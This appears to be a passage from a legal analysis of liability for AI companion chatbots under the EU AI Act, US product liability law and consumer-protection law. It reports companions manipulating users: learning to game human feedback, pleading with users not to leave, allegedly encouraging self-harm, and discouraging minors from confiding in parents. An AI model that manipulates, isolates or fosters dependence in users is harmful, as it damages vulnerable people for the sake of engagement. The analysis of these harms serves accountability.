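Under the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban also covers a system that manipulates people without any human intending it to, even though the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody has to intend the manipulation. A system might, for example, pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or learn to game human feedback. Williams and colleagues produced something very similar in their experiment on targeted manipulation.

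The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation, provided the company took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. A company could therefore defend itself by showing that it had audited its companion and fixed what it found. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could read "purposefully" more strictly.

The requirement of significant harm will probably exclude more companions than the question of intent. One of the Commission's examples of psychological harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. A plea that keeps someone talking for another minute falls far short. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can accumulate, so years of such pleas might qualify. The mild attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial probably would not, since it came with no measurable loss of health. The Future of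 Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also describes the threshold as high and some of the conditions as very subjective.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness does not count, since anyone can experience it, though the first ban may still protect lonely people. Children get more protection, and the guidelines' examples of exploitation include a system that simulates human emotions in a way that gives children an unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it.

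According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), no authority seems to have taken formal action under these bans by mid-2026. The wiki is weaker evidence than an official register would be.

### Findings, settlements and allegations

Much of the liability described in news reports consists of accusations that no court has ruled on. Mills, for instance, writes that recent cases have established "concrete legal liability" for emotionally designed AI products, but most of the article's examples are complaints and settlements.

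In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for checking users' ages inadequately, processing emotional data without a sufficient legal basis, and failing to be transparent about how it used data. The decision concerned privacy, so it does not establish that Replika made anyone dependent.

Mills also describes a 67-page complaint about Luka that three organisations had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission earlier that year. They alleged that the company used fake testimonials, manipulative upselling and designs that took advantage of vulnerable users. If that is true, the upselling would be the closest parallel to a romance fraudster's request for money. But anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it. In September 2025 the FTC opened a broader inquiry into AI companions, which gathers information from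 several companies without accusing any of them.

In January 2026, families settled five wrongful-death lawsuits in which they alleged that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. The settlements do not show whether the families' claims were strong or the company wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, because the cases ended before a court decided who was responsible.

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that in October the state made public some allegations it had previously redacted. According to the lawsuit, chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves, and one called a user who was worried about their weight "a whale". The circumstances are unclear. The suit says that some of the users were children but does not give users' ages. Oberoi could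 not reproduce the behaviour, but the company had added safety measures by then. Such open cruelty is very different from a fraudster's patient affection, so proving these allegations would do little to support the comparison with grooming.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had already sued the company by June, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safer than it was and failing to protect users from harms including emotional dependence. Arizona alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate compassion and prolong conversations, and that the chatbot encouraged minors to reveal personal information while sometimes discouraging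 them from telling their parents or friends. If true, this would combine the false warmth, one-sided disclosure and isolation found in romance fraud. OpenAI points to its safeguards and says it continues to strengthen them.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held a chatbot's maker liable for harming a user. The nearest precedent is a social media case. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health and awarded $6 million, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes as a finding that the companies had designed their services to be addictive. Lawyers for companion users could make a similar argument, but they would have to prove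 it about AI companions.

Even people who win damages from Character.AI may collect little. The company is bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

### Holding a company liable without a deceiver

A prosecutor who charges someone with fraud by false representation has to prove dishonesty. In a product liability case, the claimant instead has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect injured someone. In the United States, a claimant can often show that a design was defective by pointing to a safer one that the company could reasonably have used. A company can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger it knew or should have known about. Neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to deceive the user.

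Suppose a man's companion begs him every night not to leave, and he loses sleep until he becomes ill. His lawyers could argue that a safer design was possible, because the wellness companion Flourish let users leave without manipulation in the farewell audit. They could also argue that the company that made his companion should have known about the problem, because researchers had published the audit. They would still have to prove that the pleas made him ill. He might have been sleeping badly already and talking to the companion because he was awake.

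In 2025 a federal judge let product liability claims against Character.AI's maker proceed as far as they concerned defects in the app, rather than ideas its characters expressed. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, had brought the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over his conversations with one of the app's chatbots. Companies may argue that a chatbot's words are not a product, but engagement optimisation seems to be part of the app's design, since it determines how the app selects replies of every kind.

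US companies have also tried to rely on Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. Stan reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. Rejecting it makes sense when the company's own model writes the reply, but the case is harder when another user wrote the character.

The EU's revised product liability directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI companions. It expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised harm to psychological health, though ordinary loneliness or wasted time would not qualify. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

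Laws on unfair commercial practices look at a practice's effects and do not require physical or psychological injury. Under the EU's directive, authorities need only show that a practice is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision about a purchase or service that they would not otherwise have made. According to the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. A companion's plea could therefore break the rules even if everything in it was true.

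Iowa is suing OpenAI under the state's Consumer Fraud Act, which generally allows it to obtain an injunction or refunds for consumers without proving that anyone intended to deceive. The FTC can likewise act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their choices, whatever the company intended. If a company advertised that its companion "puts you first" while selecting replies to keep users coming back, the agency could compare the claim with the practice without deciding whether the chatbot or anyone on the staff was lying.

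The FTC can also act against an unfair practice even if it misleads nobody. It must show that the practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Under the agency's long-standing policy, small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury, but emotional harm alone is ordinarily not enough. A hidden charge or an obstructed cancellation would be much easier to challenge than a companion's plea to stay, which most people can avoid by closing the app. It may not be reasonable to expect that of users who have become dependent on the companion, but the FTC would need better evidence than researchers now have about how many such users there are.
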